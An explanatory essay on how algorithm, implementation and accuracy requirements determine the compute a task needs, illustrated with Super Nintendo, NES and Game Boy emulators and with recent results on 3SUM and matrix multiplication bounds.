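# Algorithmic efficiency, hardware speed, and what console emulation shows about required compute

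## What does it mean to say a task needs a certain amount of compute?

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses, or the rate at which a machine can calculate. Algorithmic efficiency concerns how much calculation a method uses to reach a given result. Two programs can produce the same result while one uses a thousand times as much calculation as the other. They may follow different algorithms, or they may follow the same algorithm but differ in implementation, meaning the particular program that carries it out on a particular machine. The size of the computer that performs a task is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the task requires.

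Old video game consoles illustrate this well. Since the 1990s, hobbyists have written programs called emulators that make a PC behave like a console, so the same game now runs on machines of very different speeds. Exactly emulating the Super Nintendo, Nintendo's 1990 home console, has taken a PC with hundreds of times the console's clock speed, but programmers have also rewritten a few console games to run on machines slower than the original consoles. Some people take emulation as evidence of how much compute human-level AI would need, and that argument depends on what "need" means.

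### Clock speed and the time for one frame

A processor works in step with an electrical pulse. Each pulse marks one clock cycle, and the clock speed is the number of cycles per second, measured in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). The Super Nintendo's main processor runs at up to 3.58 MHz. The Game Boy Advance, a Nintendo handheld from 2001, runs at 16.78 MHz, and an ordinary PC today runs at 3 GHz or more.

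Both consoles draw about 60 pictures, or frames, a second, so a game has roughly 16.7 milliseconds to work out what changes in the next frame. Clock speed divided by frame rate gives the number of cycles available for that work.

| Machine | Clock speed | Cycles per frame | Pixels per frame | Cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Nintendo | 3.58 MHz | about 60,000 | 57,344 | 1 |
| Game Boy Advance | 16.78 MHz | about 280,000 | 38,400 | 7 |
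| PC, drawing the Super Nintendo's picture | 3,000 MHz | 50,000,000 | 57,344 | 870 |

The Super Nintendo has a budget of 59,561 cycles per frame, calculated from the clock and frame rates in Sanglard's *The hearts of the Super Nintendo* (2024). The Game Boy Advance has exactly 280,896, according to gbadev's *Graphics Hardware Overview*. The PC has about 840 cycles for every one of the Super Nintendo's, but that ratio is a rough guide at best, because different chips do different amounts of work per cycle.

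The Sega Genesis's processor runs at 7.6 MHz, twice the clock speed of the Super Nintendo's, but it makes fewer memory accesses per second because each one takes four cycles instead of one (raddad772, 2025, *snes vs md vs gba part2 cpu*). However, each access carries 16 bits instead of 8, and the Genesis needs fewer of them because it has sixteen registers (storage slots inside the processor) where the Super Nintendo has only a few. Overall, raddad772 estimates that the Genesis is 1.5 to 2 times as powerful, though careful programming on the Super Nintendo can close much of that gap.

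Even a single chip may run at more than one speed. The Super Nintendo's processor slows to 2.68 MHz when it uses slower memory, which it does most of the time, and at that speed it has only about 45,000 cycles per frame.

Slow memory hurt the Nintendo 64 more. Copetti, in *Nintendo 64 Architecture*, puts the delay before requested data arrives at around 640 nanoseconds, or 60 cycles of the console's 93.75 MHz processor. After that delay, consecutive items arrived at up to 500 megabytes a second, so a program that read its data in order did far better than one that jumped around in memory.

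The main processor doesn't do all of a console's work. The Super Nintendo's processor has about one cycle per pixel, which is too few to draw the picture itself. Copetti's *Super Nintendo Architecture* describes how two graphics chips draw it while a separate processor and synthesiser produce the sound, all in parallel. The Game Boy Advance also has graphics hardware, but it has no sound processor of that kind, so its main processor has to use some of the same 280,896 cycles to mix most of the music.

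Scientists and AI researchers usually count arithmetic operations instead of cycles. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. A modern chip completes many FLOP in each cycle because it has several processors, or cores, that run in parallel, and each core works on several numbers at once. A server with 18 cores at 2.9 GHz, each able to finish 16 FLOP per cycle, has a peak rate of about 835 billion FLOP/s, though most programs run far below that.

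### Hardware, algorithm and implementation

A task can finish sooner because of a faster machine, a better algorithm, or a better implementation. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that most future gains will have to come from algorithms, software and chip design, now that transistors cannot get much smaller.

A better algorithm can more than make up for slower hardware. Suppose a computer must add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Adding them one at a time takes about a million additions, which a machine that does a billion steps a second finishes in about 1 millisecond. But the numbers can be grouped into 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, such as 1 and 1,000,000 or 2 and 999,999. In general, the sum from 1 to n is n(n+1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving to compute. A machine that does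 only a million steps a second, 1,000 times slower than the first, finishes those three steps in 3 microseconds, more than 300 times sooner.

The slow machine's advantage depends on the size of the problem. It always takes 3 microseconds, and in that time the fast machine can add 3,000 numbers, so the fast machine wins on any shorter list. The example also counts multiplying two seven-digit numbers as a single step, but a real old processor would need many. The Super Nintendo's hardware multiplies 8-bit numbers (0 to 255) in 8 cycles, and it would need nine of these multiplications, plus additions to combine them. Even if the whole job took several hundred cycles, the console would finish in about a tenth of a millisecond, well before the fast machine finished adding the numbers one by one.

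The line between algorithm and implementation is not sharp, because a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can change the algorithm. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, gave the same adding loop to two compilers. GCC produced a loop that handles two numbers on each pass. Clang replaced the loop with a few instructions equivalent to the formula, so the machine ran a faster algorithm than the one the programmer had written.

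Implementation alone can matter just as much. In the MIT course *Software Performance Engineering*, Chen (2025) multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 grids of numbers on the 18-core server described above. The textbook method needs 2 × 4,096³ FLOP, about 137 billion. It took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours, in Python, a convenient but slow language. The same three nested loops took 1,156 seconds in C.

Chen then changed only the order of the loops, and the time fell to 178 seconds. A processor fetches data from main memory in blocks and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. With this order, the next number is usually already in the cache. With the worst order, the program took 3,057 seconds because it had to fetch data from main memory much more often. With the faster order, compiler optimisation cut the time to 55 seconds, and using all 18 cores cut it to 3. Splitting the grids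 repeatedly into quarters, so the pieces fit in the caches, brought it to 1.3 seconds, and instructions that handle several numbers at once brought it to 0.39.

The last version is 53,292 times faster than the first, on the same server and with the same 137 billion FLOP. It still reaches only 42% of the peak rate. Someone who had seen only the Python run might well have concluded that the calculation takes six hours on such a server. Chen warns that matrix multiplication is an exception, and that most programs offer less room for improvement.

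### The task has to be specified

An emulator is a program that lets one machine, the host, run software written for another, the guest. When a PC emulates a Super Nintendo to run one of its games, the PC is the host and the Super Nintendo is the guest. A port is a version of a program that someone has adapted or rewritten to run on another machine without an emulator.

A port has to reproduce one game, while an emulator has to reproduce the behaviour of a machine well enough for games its author may never have seen. Either can take a lot of compute. The port of Sonic the Hedgehog from the Genesis to the Game Boy Advance runs badly, even though the newer processor has more than twice the clock speed. raddad772 suspects that the programmers treated the new chip as if it were the old one, and the music took up processor time as well.

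An emulator can save compute by matching the console less closely, but this risks errors. The mGBA project, which makes a Game Boy Advance emulator, distinguishes several degrees of accuracy. In cycle-accurate emulation, every part of the emulated console acts at the correct clock cycle relative to the others. Cycle-count accuracy is looser. Each operation must take the right total time, but it runs to the end before another part runs, so events that overlapped on the console may not overlap in the emulator. High-level emulation goes further and replaces a whole component with code written for the host machine that has the same visible effect.

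Most people are content with an emulated game that has no obvious bugs, but any inaccuracy is a problem for speedrunners, who compete to finish games in the shortest time. The compute it takes to run a Super Nintendo game on a PC therefore depends on how accurate the emulation has to be.

Ordinary arithmetic has the same feature. One of Chen's steps lets the compiler relax the rules for arithmetic on fractional numbers, which can change the last digits of the answer. This step, combined with letting the compiler use every instruction the chip offers, cut the running time from 1.3 seconds to 0.7.

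A task can also need less compute when only part of the answer is required. The full product of two matrices can have N² entries, and any method needs at least one operation to write down each one. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses fewer than N² operations when only a small, chosen share of the entries matters.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the minimum

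For a given task, error tolerance and kind of machine, there is a minimum amount of compute needed. A working program sets an upper bound on that minimum, so if it uses 137 billion FLOP, the minimum is 137 billion or less. A program that uses less compute lowers the bound. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the minimum has been reached, since a more efficient program may not have been written yet.

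A lower bound is much harder to get, because it has to hold for every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. The easy lower bounds come from the time it takes to read the input or write the output. For stronger bounds, computer scientists have mostly relied on assumptions.

The assumed minimum number of steps for a problem called 3SUM turned out to be too high. The problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. For decades nobody found a substantially faster one, and theorists adopted the hypothesis that none exists. They had proved this only for programs restricted to a narrow kind of test on three inputs at a time. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It turns the problem into counting triangles in a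 network and solves that with matrix multiplication, so the old proof does not apply to it.

The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, and these formulas leave out constant factors that almost certainly outweigh the difference. But the result disproved the supposed minimum and undermined everything that relied on it. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, points out that a large body of lower bounds became "vacuous", including one for deciding whether a robot can get past a set of obstacles. Fischer restores many of them using another unproved assumption, and describes such assumptions as guides to where a search for faster algorithms is unlikely to succeed. Read that way, they reflect the limits of current techniques. Work on the upper bound continued too, and by mid-November Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026),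 in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found a different and simpler fast algorithm.

Occasionally the two bounds meet. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25 and that no arithmetic method can achieve a smaller exponent, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The textbook method grows as n³. For Chen's matrices the two formulas differ by a factor of 512, but constant factors could shrink or reverse that gap. Even an exact growth rate does not determine how many operations a particular multiplication needs, let alone how many seconds it takes.

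The speed of the machine that first performed a task is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the compute the task needs. A Super Nintendo game might run on a processor slower than the console's 3.58 MHz one, because nobody has shown that the game's code was the shortest possible, and a game that finishes its work early just waits for the next frame. Nintendo also chose a conservative and fairly cheap processor for a whole library of games, not the slowest one that would run this game. Nor is 3.58 MHz an upper bound for other machines. A computer with the same processor but no graphics or sound chips would fail to run the game, because those chips did some of the work. A true upper bound has to count every chip in the console, and it holds only for machines that divide the work in the same way. A PC running an emulator also gives an upper bound, but it is far looser and applies to a harder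 task, since the emulator has to imitate the console as well as play the game.

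## Why does an exact emulator need a computer far faster than the console?

A console game consists of instructions for a processor that the PC does not have, so an emulator has to reproduce that processor's work in software. The simplest method is interpretation, in which the emulator carries out the game's instructions one at a time. Recompilation, which translates the game's code into the PC's own instructions, is faster but more complicated. Interpretation uses many PC cycles for each console cycle, but an exact emulator spends most of its computing time keeping the emulated chips in step with one another.

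### One instruction at a time

Near (2019), in *Cooperative Threading*, uses the example of an instruction that loads a number from memory. Near, earlier known as byuu, wrote the Super Nintendo emulator bsnes, which later became higan. An interpreter handles the instruction in four steps:

1. It fetches the instruction. The emulator keeps the address of the next instruction in a variable. It reads the byte at that address, which in this case is 185, and moves the address forward.
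2. It decodes the byte by jumping to the piece of its own code that deals with 185. On the Super Nintendo's processor, 185 means "take the address in the next two bytes, add register Y to it, and load the byte found there into register A".
3. It carries out the instruction. Registers A and Y are ordinary variables in the emulator, which reads the two halves of the address, adds Y, reads the byte at the result and stores it in A.
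4. It updates the clocks. The real processor takes four cycles over this instruction, or five if adding Y changes the upper half of the address. The emulator adds the same amount of time to its record of how far the other chips have fallen behind.

Even reading a byte takes extra work in an emulator. On the console, the wiring directs each address to the right chip, but an emulator has to check in software whether the address belongs to the cartridge, memory or another chip.

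Suppose the PC takes 100 cycles to emulate each instruction. The Super Nintendo executes about 900,000 instructions a second at four cycles each, so the PC would spend 90 million cycles a second. That is only 3% of a 3 GHz processor's cycles.

### Chips that run at the same time

The Super Nintendo's chips run in parallel, but a program on one core does one thing at a time. The emulator therefore emulates one chip for a while and then emulates the others until they catch up.

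An exact emulator has to keep track of which chip is ahead. *Schedulers* (Near, 2020) explains how bsnes does this with a single counter for each pair of chips. The main processor runs off a master clock that ticks 21,477,272 times a second, and each processor cycle takes 6 to 12 ticks. The sound processor has its own clock, which ticks 24,576,000 times a second. For every tick the main processor advances, bsnes subtracts 24,576,000 from the counter, and for every tick the sound processor advances, it adds 21,477,272. Once both have run for exactly one second, the counter is back at zero. When the counter isn't zero, its sign shows which chip is ahead.

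Emulation is more accurate when the emulator switches between simulating the console's chips more often. In mGBA's example, an imaginary console's processor takes two cycles per operation and its graphics chip draws one pixel per cycle. A cycle-accurate emulator does the first half of the operation, draws a pixel, does the second half and draws another pixel. A cycle-count-accurate emulator finishes the whole operation and then draws both pixels, but sets the timings as if it had drawn them during the operation.

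The two designs usually produce the same picture. But if the operation changes a colour in its second cycle, the console draws the first pixel in the old colour, while the cycle-count-accurate emulator draws both pixels after the change and so gives the first one the new colour by mistake.

mGBA's developer ran into a real case of this with the Nintendo DS, a handheld whose processor sends drawing commands to a queue of limited size. One instruction can send several commands, and if the queue fills up partway through, the console pauses the processor in the middle of the instruction. The emulator treated each instruction as indivisible, so it could not pause there. It worked through part of the queue early to make room, which is incorrect behaviour, though the developer expected such conflicts to be rare on newer consoles.

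Running each chip on a separate core of the PC does not solve the problem. The time a PC takes to run a piece of code depends on the processor and the compiler and is very hard to predict, so the cores would repeatedly have to stop and wait for one another. The higan documentation explains that using several cores would not shorten this waiting. The operating system's task switching is also too slow. Near estimates that it can make at most a few hundred thousand switches a second on a single core, and accurate Super Nintendo emulation involves tens of millions.

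An emulator that stops in the middle of an instruction also has to record where it stopped. The traditional method is a state machine, which stores the current step in variables that the emulator checks every time it resumes emulating the chip. A Super Nintendo emulator needs three levels of this (the instruction, the cycle within it and the part of the cycle), because other chips respond to a read only partway through a cycle.

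bsnes uses cooperative threads instead. Each emulated chip gets its own stack, an area of memory that holds a program's unfinished work, and bsnes switches chips by swapping one stack for another. The programmer can then write each instruction as a plain sequence of steps, and Near's code for the example shrinks from dozens of lines to a handful.

### What switching cost in bsnes

Near began bsnes in 2004 to reproduce the Super Nintendo's hardware, while most emulators aimed only to make the games work. Near (2007) reported in *State of Emulation II* that by August 2007 bsnes ran all of the roughly 3,000 commercial games with no known bugs, not counting the extra processors that some cartridges contain.

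The console draws its picture pixel by pixel, at about 10.75 million pixels a second. bsnes still took one large shortcut by drawing a whole line at once, as every other Super Nintendo emulator of the time did, so it synchronised the processor and graphics chip only about 15,750 times a second. Near calculated that drawing pixel by pixel on a mid-range Pentium 4 would take over 1,200 milliseconds of switching between the two emulated chips for each second of the game.

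Dividing 1,200 milliseconds by 10.75 million switches gives about 112 nanoseconds per switch. The console moves on to the next pixel every 93 nanoseconds, so switching alone would have made the PC fall behind. At 15,750 switches a second, switching would have taken less than 2 milliseconds of each second.

A switch takes 112 nanoseconds, or 280 cycles on a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4, which is a lot for a routine that Near wrote in about twelve lines of machine-level code. Much of that time is lost indirectly, because a modern processor works on a long queue of upcoming instructions at once and a switch disrupts that queue. Near compares this to workers having to clear an assembly line for a different product tens of millions of times a second.

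An emulator can save time by switching between processors less often. The main processor runs at 3.58 MHz and the sound processor at 1.024 MHz, so keeping them in step on every cycle would take millions of switches a second. But the two communicate through only four memory addresses. bsnes lets the main processor run ahead until it reads one of those addresses, and only then runs the sound processor up to the same moment. The result is the same because the sound processor can't affect the main processor before that read.

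In 2007 this took about 20,000 switches per emulated second, or just over 2 milliseconds at 112 nanoseconds per switch. By 2019 Near put the number of switches at a few thousand.

The graphics chip was harder to treat this way. The main processor constantly tracks which part of the picture the chip is drawing and uses that position to trigger interrupts, which make the processor stop its current work and run another routine. By 2007, Near had spent years looking for a way to run the two chips out of order without finding one.

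### Why each gain in accuracy costs more

Near described the trade-off between speed and accuracy as a steep curve, where a small loss of speed at first makes many more games work but a large loss later fixes very few. By 2007 bsnes needed a Core 2, then Intel's current line of processors, to run at full speed. Near expected that drawing pixel by pixel would raise the requirements about tenfold without fixing any games, since every known game already ran.

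An exact emulator needs so much computing power because it does extra work for every game, though only a few games need it. Most games change the graphics settings only between lines of the screen. If one game changes them in the middle of a line, the emulator has to allow for such a change at every pixel of every game.

The alternative is to find a compromise that happens to work for every game. bsnes drew each line when the console would have reached clock position 512 in that line. Drawing two positions earlier broke the game Battle Blaze, and drawing four positions later broke another game.

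But Near's estimate of the benefit was too low, because it counted only known bugs. In 2010 Near finished a version that drew by the pixel, and reported in *State of Emulation III* (Near, 2010) that it had revealed a missing feature in Air Strike Patrol. The game briefly changes the screen brightness in the middle of several lines to draw the shadow of the player's plane. Emulators that drew by the line left out the shadow, but the game still seemed to run perfectly. The shadow shows where the plane's bombs will fall, which makes the game substantially easier.

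Another bug went unfixed because few people play far enough to reach it. In level 6-1 of Speedy Gonzales, the player has to hit a switch to finish the level, and until shortly before Near's 2010 report, doing so froze the game on every emulator. The game's code mistakenly reads from an address that no chip responds to and waits for a particular value. On the console, a read eventually happens immediately after an automatic memory transfer, which leaves that value behind. An emulator reproduces this only if its timing is accurate enough.

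Some of the work on timing fixed no known game. Near spent two weeks writing tests for a two-clock-tick delay that can occur when an interrupt arrives. Interrupts typically come once a frame, and a frame lasts about 357,000 ticks.

### What later versions needed

In August 2010 Near put the slowdown from drawing by the pixel at about 40%, having expected 200 to 300%. The slowdown was smaller than expected because the emulator could still run the processor and the graphics chip out of order, synchronising them only when necessary.

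But in another post from 2010, byuu's *A Fork in the Road*, Near wrote that the pixel-based version was three times slower than the line-based ones, and that even top-end PCs could not run it at a playable speed. Near did not reconcile the two figures, and they may compare different versions. Either way, the slowdown was much smaller than the increase in synchronisation, which rose by a factor of 684 according to the same post. Synchronisation is only part of the work, and emulating the other chips took as much computation as before.

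That year Near also split the program into an accurate version and a fast one, and both remained as settings in higan. The program's user guide, higan (2014), gives their speeds on a 4.4 GHz Core i7, which the table converts into PC cycles. The last column assumes that emulation speed is proportional to clock speed.

| Setting and game | Frames per second | PC cycles per frame | PC cycles per Super Nintendo cycle | Clock speed needed for full speed |
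|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, Zelda 3 | 495 | 8.9 million | 150 | 0.5 GHz |
| Balanced, Zelda 3 | 295 | 14.9 million | 250 | 0.9 GHz |
| Accuracy, Zelda 3 | 135 | 32.6 million | 550 | 2.0 GHz |
| Accuracy, heaviest parts of Mega Man X3 | 65 | 67.7 million | 1,140 | 4.1 GHz |

For the same game on the same PC, the accuracy setting uses 3.7 times as much compute as the performance setting. Mega Man X3 is more demanding partly because its cartridge contains an extra processor, which the emulator must also imitate.

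The clock speeds apply only to that kind of chip. On a 1.6 GHz Intel Atom, a low-power processor for small laptops, the performance setting ran Zelda 3 at 80 frames a second. The Atom used 20 million cycles per frame, more than twice as many as the Core i7, because it does less in each cycle.

higan's later documentation gives requirements in terms of processors. Ordinary Super Nintendo games need an Intel Core 2 Duo. Games with the SuperFX, another extra processor, need one of Intel's Ivy Bridge chips, which are several years newer, and the wire-frame animations in Mega Man X2 need something faster still.

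In 2019 Near brought back the name bsnes for a separate emulator that put speed first. Emulation64's *bsnes v108 released!* (2019) lists a 25% speed increase over the previous version and a graphics renderer that can use several cores. Users could still choose accuracy equal to higan's, though the emulator then ran more slowly.

The fast renderer again worked line by line and brought back the old compromises. Softpedia's *What's new in bsnes 114* (2020) lists special timing for individual games, including NHL '94, Super SWIV and Winter Olympics. In 2007 Near had called such game-specific adjustments the worst kind of hack.

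Other programmers' emulators show a similar gap. Users in the forum thread *Mesen-S (SNES) core* gave informal timings for the game Contra 3. Mesen-S, a new and fairly accurate emulator, ran it at 240 frames a second, bsnes 107.1 at 268, and Snes9x, which trades accuracy for speed, at around 1,000. Mesen-S's developer wrote that no very accurate emulator could match Snes9x's speed.

### How much of the cost was a choice

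Near argued in 2007 that speed and accuracy are "in direct conflict", and that although optimisation helps, a programmer eventually has to give up one for the other. Near challenged anyone to write an emulator that ran as many games as bsnes, without game-specific hacks, at more than twice its speed.

mGBA's developer disagrees about how much of the slowness follows from accuracy. On this view, a large part of higan's slowness came from Near's decision to write code that other people could read as documentation of the hardware. A carefully optimised emulator could be significantly faster without losing much accuracy, though when the developer wrote this, nobody had made one for the Super Nintendo.

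mGBA's own Game Boy emulation shows how. It works at the level of single cycles but groups operations into batches, and splits a batch only when another chip interferes. Suppose the graphics chip has 160 pixels to draw in a line. If nothing else happens, the emulator draws all 160 in one go. If the processor changes a colour after the 60th pixel, it draws 60, makes the change and draws the other 100. The picture is the same as if the emulator had stopped after every pixel, but it stopped once instead of 160 times.

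This resembles Near's method for the sound processor, so the two programmers agree on more than their general statements suggest. Near also admitted giving up some speed for readable code. higan used cooperative threads for every chip, even where a state machine would have been faster, because Near wanted the code to be consistent. By Near's informal observations, a state machine with one level beats cooperative threads "by a good margin", and threads are faster when the emulation needs two or more levels.

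Another emulator programmer, raddad772 (2024), tried to show by experiment that cooperative threads made higan slow. *The journey so far* describes the test, a Super Nintendo emulator written in JavaScript that used state machines throughout. raddad772 was satisfied that the new design gave cycle-level detail at a higher speed, but gives no timings. Most of the graphics code also came from bsnes's fast renderer, so the experiment is better evidence about emulating the processors than about drawing pixel by pixel, which was the most demanding part.

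Two later programs are better evidence that Near's code left room for improvement. The GNU Guix software catalogue entry *jg-bsnes* describes a modified bsnes that uses much less processor time than the original without losing accuracy, although still more than ZSNES, a fast but inaccurate emulator from the 1990s. Near also wrote the emulator byuu, and the *byuu emulator* announcement claims more than double higan's speed on Super Nintendo games. Near's stated aim was to combine higan's accuracy with bsnes's speed, but the announcement does not say how much accuracy, if any, the faster code lost.

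Higan required a PC perhaps twice as powerful as exact emulation needs. Even without that excess, exact emulation is much slower than the fastest emulators. In the Contra 3 timings, Snes9x was about four times as fast as either bsnes or Mesen-S, which were both faster than the higan-derived emulator.

### Simulating the circuit itself

bsnes imitates what each chip does in each cycle. A more detailed kind of emulator imitates the electronic parts inside the chips. For the earliest arcade games there is no other faithful way, because they had no processor and no program. Pong (1972) was a circuit board with a few dozen simple logic chips, wired so that they produced the picture and sounds directly.

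According to the retro-gaming project Recalbox, DICE (Discrete Integrated Circuit Emulator) simulates such boards one logic gate at a time. A logic gate is a small circuit that turns one or more on/off signals into another. When a gate's output changes, the gates connected to it may change too, so the emulator has to follow each change through the circuit.

The arcade games that DICE emulates are simple, but simulating them takes a lot of computation. According to the Emulation General Wiki, the original version of DICE, last updated in 2014, needed at least a mid-range gaming PC to run at full speed. Memory was sometimes a problem too. Slashdot's *New Release of DICE, the CPU-Less Arcade Game Emulator, Adds Four Games* quotes a warning that Pin Pong, from 1974, needed about 900 megabytes because its background graphics were hard to optimise.

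The demands no longer look so severe. Libretro's documentation for a current version of DICE lists 21 games made between 1972 and 1977 and describes the hardware requirements as "Minimal".

A console has far more gates than a Pong board. The programmer aappleby built GateBoy, which simulates most of the original Game Boy gate by gate, based on photographs of its chip. The processor part is a reconstruction because the photographs of it were too blurry. GateBoy ran at 6 to 8 frames a second on a processor of about 4 GHz, roughly a tenth of the console's speed. A reworked version later ran at more than 60 frames a second.

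The next level down is the transistor, the electrical switch from which chipmakers build gates. A poster in the NESdev thread *Transistor level emulation* asked why a PC could not simulate the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), the Super Nintendo's predecessor, at this level in real time, since the work per step grows only in proportion to the number of transistors. By the thread's estimates, the console's processor chip has about 10,000 transistors and its graphics chip about 16,000.

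An exact emulator needs a fast computer because it has to simulate so many steps each second. The NES's master clock ticks about 21.5 million times a second, so checking all 26,000 transistors once per tick would take about 560 billion checks a second. A 3 GHz core has 3 billion cycles a second, or one for about every 190 checks. A simulator can skip transistors whose surroundings have not changed, but then it has to keep track of what did change.

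These simulators are far too slow for playing games. MetalNES, a transistor-level NES simulator, took minutes to produce each frame, according to HotHardware's *MetalNES Is The Ultimate NES Emulator*. AprVisual, a later project, rewrote the core of MetalNES for speed but still ran hundreds of times slower than the console. At 300 times slower, each frame takes 5 seconds.

The rewrite is therefore much faster than MetalNES, but AprVisual's developer calls the remaining gap "essentially algorithmic, not a coding detail". The project planned to close it by automatically converting groups of transistors into simpler descriptions of what they do.

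Even a transistor-level simulator is not an exact copy. As a poster in the NESdev thread pointed out, it does not simulate individual electrons. Near made a similar point about the Super Nintendo in 2007. Clock crystals differ slightly from console to console, and the same console can give different outputs for the same inputs, so there is no single behaviour for an emulator to match exactly.

Icer Addis, who wrote MetalNES, also wrote NESticle, one of the fastest NES emulators of the 1990s, which could run the console's games on a 486 PC.

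## How did emulators in the 1990s run on much slower PCs?

NESticle and its contemporaries ran on slow PCs mainly because they did less work than bsnes. Programmers in the 1990s skipped steps that most players would not miss and carefully optimized the remaining code for the PC's processor. Skipping steps made the emulators less accurate, while the main drawback of optimizing the code was the time it took.

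### Drawing lines, tiles and whole frames

The Super Nintendo stores its backgrounds as grids of reusable tiles, each 8 by 8 pixels. To colour a pixel, an emulator has to find the tile that covers it, read the tile's data and look up the colour in a table. An emulator that draws one pixel at a time has to find a tile 57,344 times per frame for each background layer. If it draws a line at a time, it finds a tile once for every eight neighbouring pixels, or about 7,200 times. If it draws whole tiles, it does this about 900 times.

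ZSNES, a Super Nintendo emulator from 1997, used both of the faster methods. Archaic Ruins' *ZSNES*, a page on a late-1990s emulation website, lists an old graphics engine that drew line by line and a new one that combined line-by-line and tile-by-tile drawing.

An emulator can save even more computation by drawing the whole frame at once, but this works only if the game never changes the graphics settings partway through the frame. Super Mario Bros. on the NES changes the scroll setting partway down every frame to keep the score still at the top of the screen while the level scrolls beneath it. If an emulator drew the whole frame with one setting, the score would scroll away with the level.

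Drawing a whole line at a time works for that game, but not for games that make changes in the middle of a line. Many Super Nintendo games do this by accident because they miss the short gap between lines. On the console, only the left end of the line is wrong, often where nobody can see it, but an emulator may get the whole line wrong. Near blamed this for the flickering line that many emulators showed above the status display in Super Metroid and between the two halves of the split screen in Super Mario Kart.

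The simplest way for an emulator to save work was to skip drawing some frames. On a slow PC, ZSNES could skip up to nine frames in a row, which left about six pictures a second while the game itself ran at the right speed. Skipping frames helped only when drawing was the bottleneck, as it sometimes was. According to O'Reilly's summary of the documentation for the NES emulator RockNES, a 233 MHz Pentium could emulate 60 frames a second but display only 35 of them, while a 300 MHz Pentium II with a better graphics card could emulate and display all 60.

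### Loose timing and patches for single games

The time a Super Nintendo instruction takes depends on the size of the numbers, the address and the memory speed. An emulator saves work by ignoring some of these. ZSNES's developers admitted that their cycle counts were wrong. They gave the example of an instruction on 16-bit numbers, which should take one cycle longer than the same instruction on 8-bit numbers. They wrote that, as a result, "a lot of games" would not run or would display badly. According to the review on the same Archaic Ruins page, almost all games worked, so either the errors mattered less than the developers feared or their list was out of date.

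Emulators also skipped checks that the console's hardware makes. The NES accepts data for its video memory only while it is not drawing the picture, but NESticle accepted it at any time. Commercial games still ran correctly because their programmers had tested them on the console and already followed this rule. But according to NESdev, a reference site for NES programmers, some amateurs who tested new games only in emulators accidentally wrote games that the console cannot run.

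When a shortcut broke a popular game, a programmer could add a patch for that game alone. Near's example is a game that crashes because the emulator's processor timing is slightly off. Correcting the timing takes a lot of work, and speeding up the emulated processor for every game would break others. So the emulator checks which game is loaded and speeds up the processor only for that one. The patch takes almost no compute, but it doesn't help other games with the same problem, and it may stop working when someone improves the rest of the emulator.

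Even bsnes had something close to a patch for one game. The racing game Uniracers writes to the memory for movable objects while the console is drawing, and the data always lands at one address. Nobody knew why, so in 2007 bsnes sent every such write to that address, whichever game was running. Near knew of no other commercial game that wrote to this memory during drawing, and called the solution a game-specific hack in disguise.

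### Assembly language

In assembly language, the programmer chooses each machine instruction instead of leaving the choice to a compiler, and decides which values stay in the registers, where the processor can reach them fastest. These choices matter a great deal in an emulator because it repeats the same short routines millions of times a second.

The programmer zsKnight wrote ZSNES in assembly, which TechSpot's *ZSNES programmer reemerges decades later to discuss the legendary emulator* suggests probably made it faster. In the same article, zsKnight recalls that an earlier emulator, Super Pasofami, ran at about 10 frames a second. A comparison of two NES emulators also suggests that the choice of language mattered. According to Archaic Ruins (1998), NES496, written in C++, needed a Pentium of at least 133 MHz, even though it drew the picture a line at a time and had no sound yet. NESticle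 ran on a 486, the generation before the Pentium. But NES496 was unfinished and used a more demanding display mode, so the language explains only part of the gap.

Assembly code works on only one family of processors. ZSNES's *Readme*, from around 2007, rules out versions for anything other than PC-type processors and recommends Snes9x to everyone else.

Moving code to assembly could also introduce errors. The Pilotwings cartridge contains an extra math chip, the DSP-1. The ZSNES programmers wrote their own versions of the chip's functions and converted them to assembly, using whole numbers to represent fractions. Some results were too imprecise, so they removed those functions, and Pilotwings did not run properly. The later Readme lists the chip as fully emulated.

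### Translating code while the game runs

If a game repeats a loop 10,000 times, an interpreter decodes each instruction in it 10,000 times.

Dynamic recompilation avoids decoding the same game instructions every time they run. The emulator takes a block of the game's instructions, usually everything up to the next jump, and writes PC instructions that have the same effect. It keeps the translated block in a translation cache in memory, along with the block's original address in the game. When the game returns to that address, the emulator runs the stored translation.

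Suppose interpreting an instruction takes 100 PC cycles, translating it takes 1,000, and running the translation takes 10. If the game executes the instruction once, translation takes about ten times as long as interpretation. After 12 executions it is slightly faster, and after 10,000 it is almost ten times as fast. The translator can also drop unnecessary work. For example, the NES's processor records after most calculations whether the result was zero, and the translated code can skip this if the next instruction overwrites the record without reading it.

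The emulator must discard a translation if the game changes the code it came from. Large NES games also switch different parts of the cartridge into the same range of addresses, so an address alone does not identify a block of code. Timing is also less accurate, because the other chips can normally act only between blocks. An emulator that must let them act in the middle of an instruction loses much of the benefit of translation.

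NES emulators used the method too. NEStra's *README* (1999) credits assembly and "code translation" for fast emulation on fairly modest PCs.

### NESticle, ZSNES and the 25 MHz figure

It is plausible that emulators in the 1990s ran NES games on a 25 MHz PC, but not that they ran Super Nintendo games on one, though people often repeat both claims. In 2007, Near used a "25MHz 486" as shorthand for an obsolete computer.

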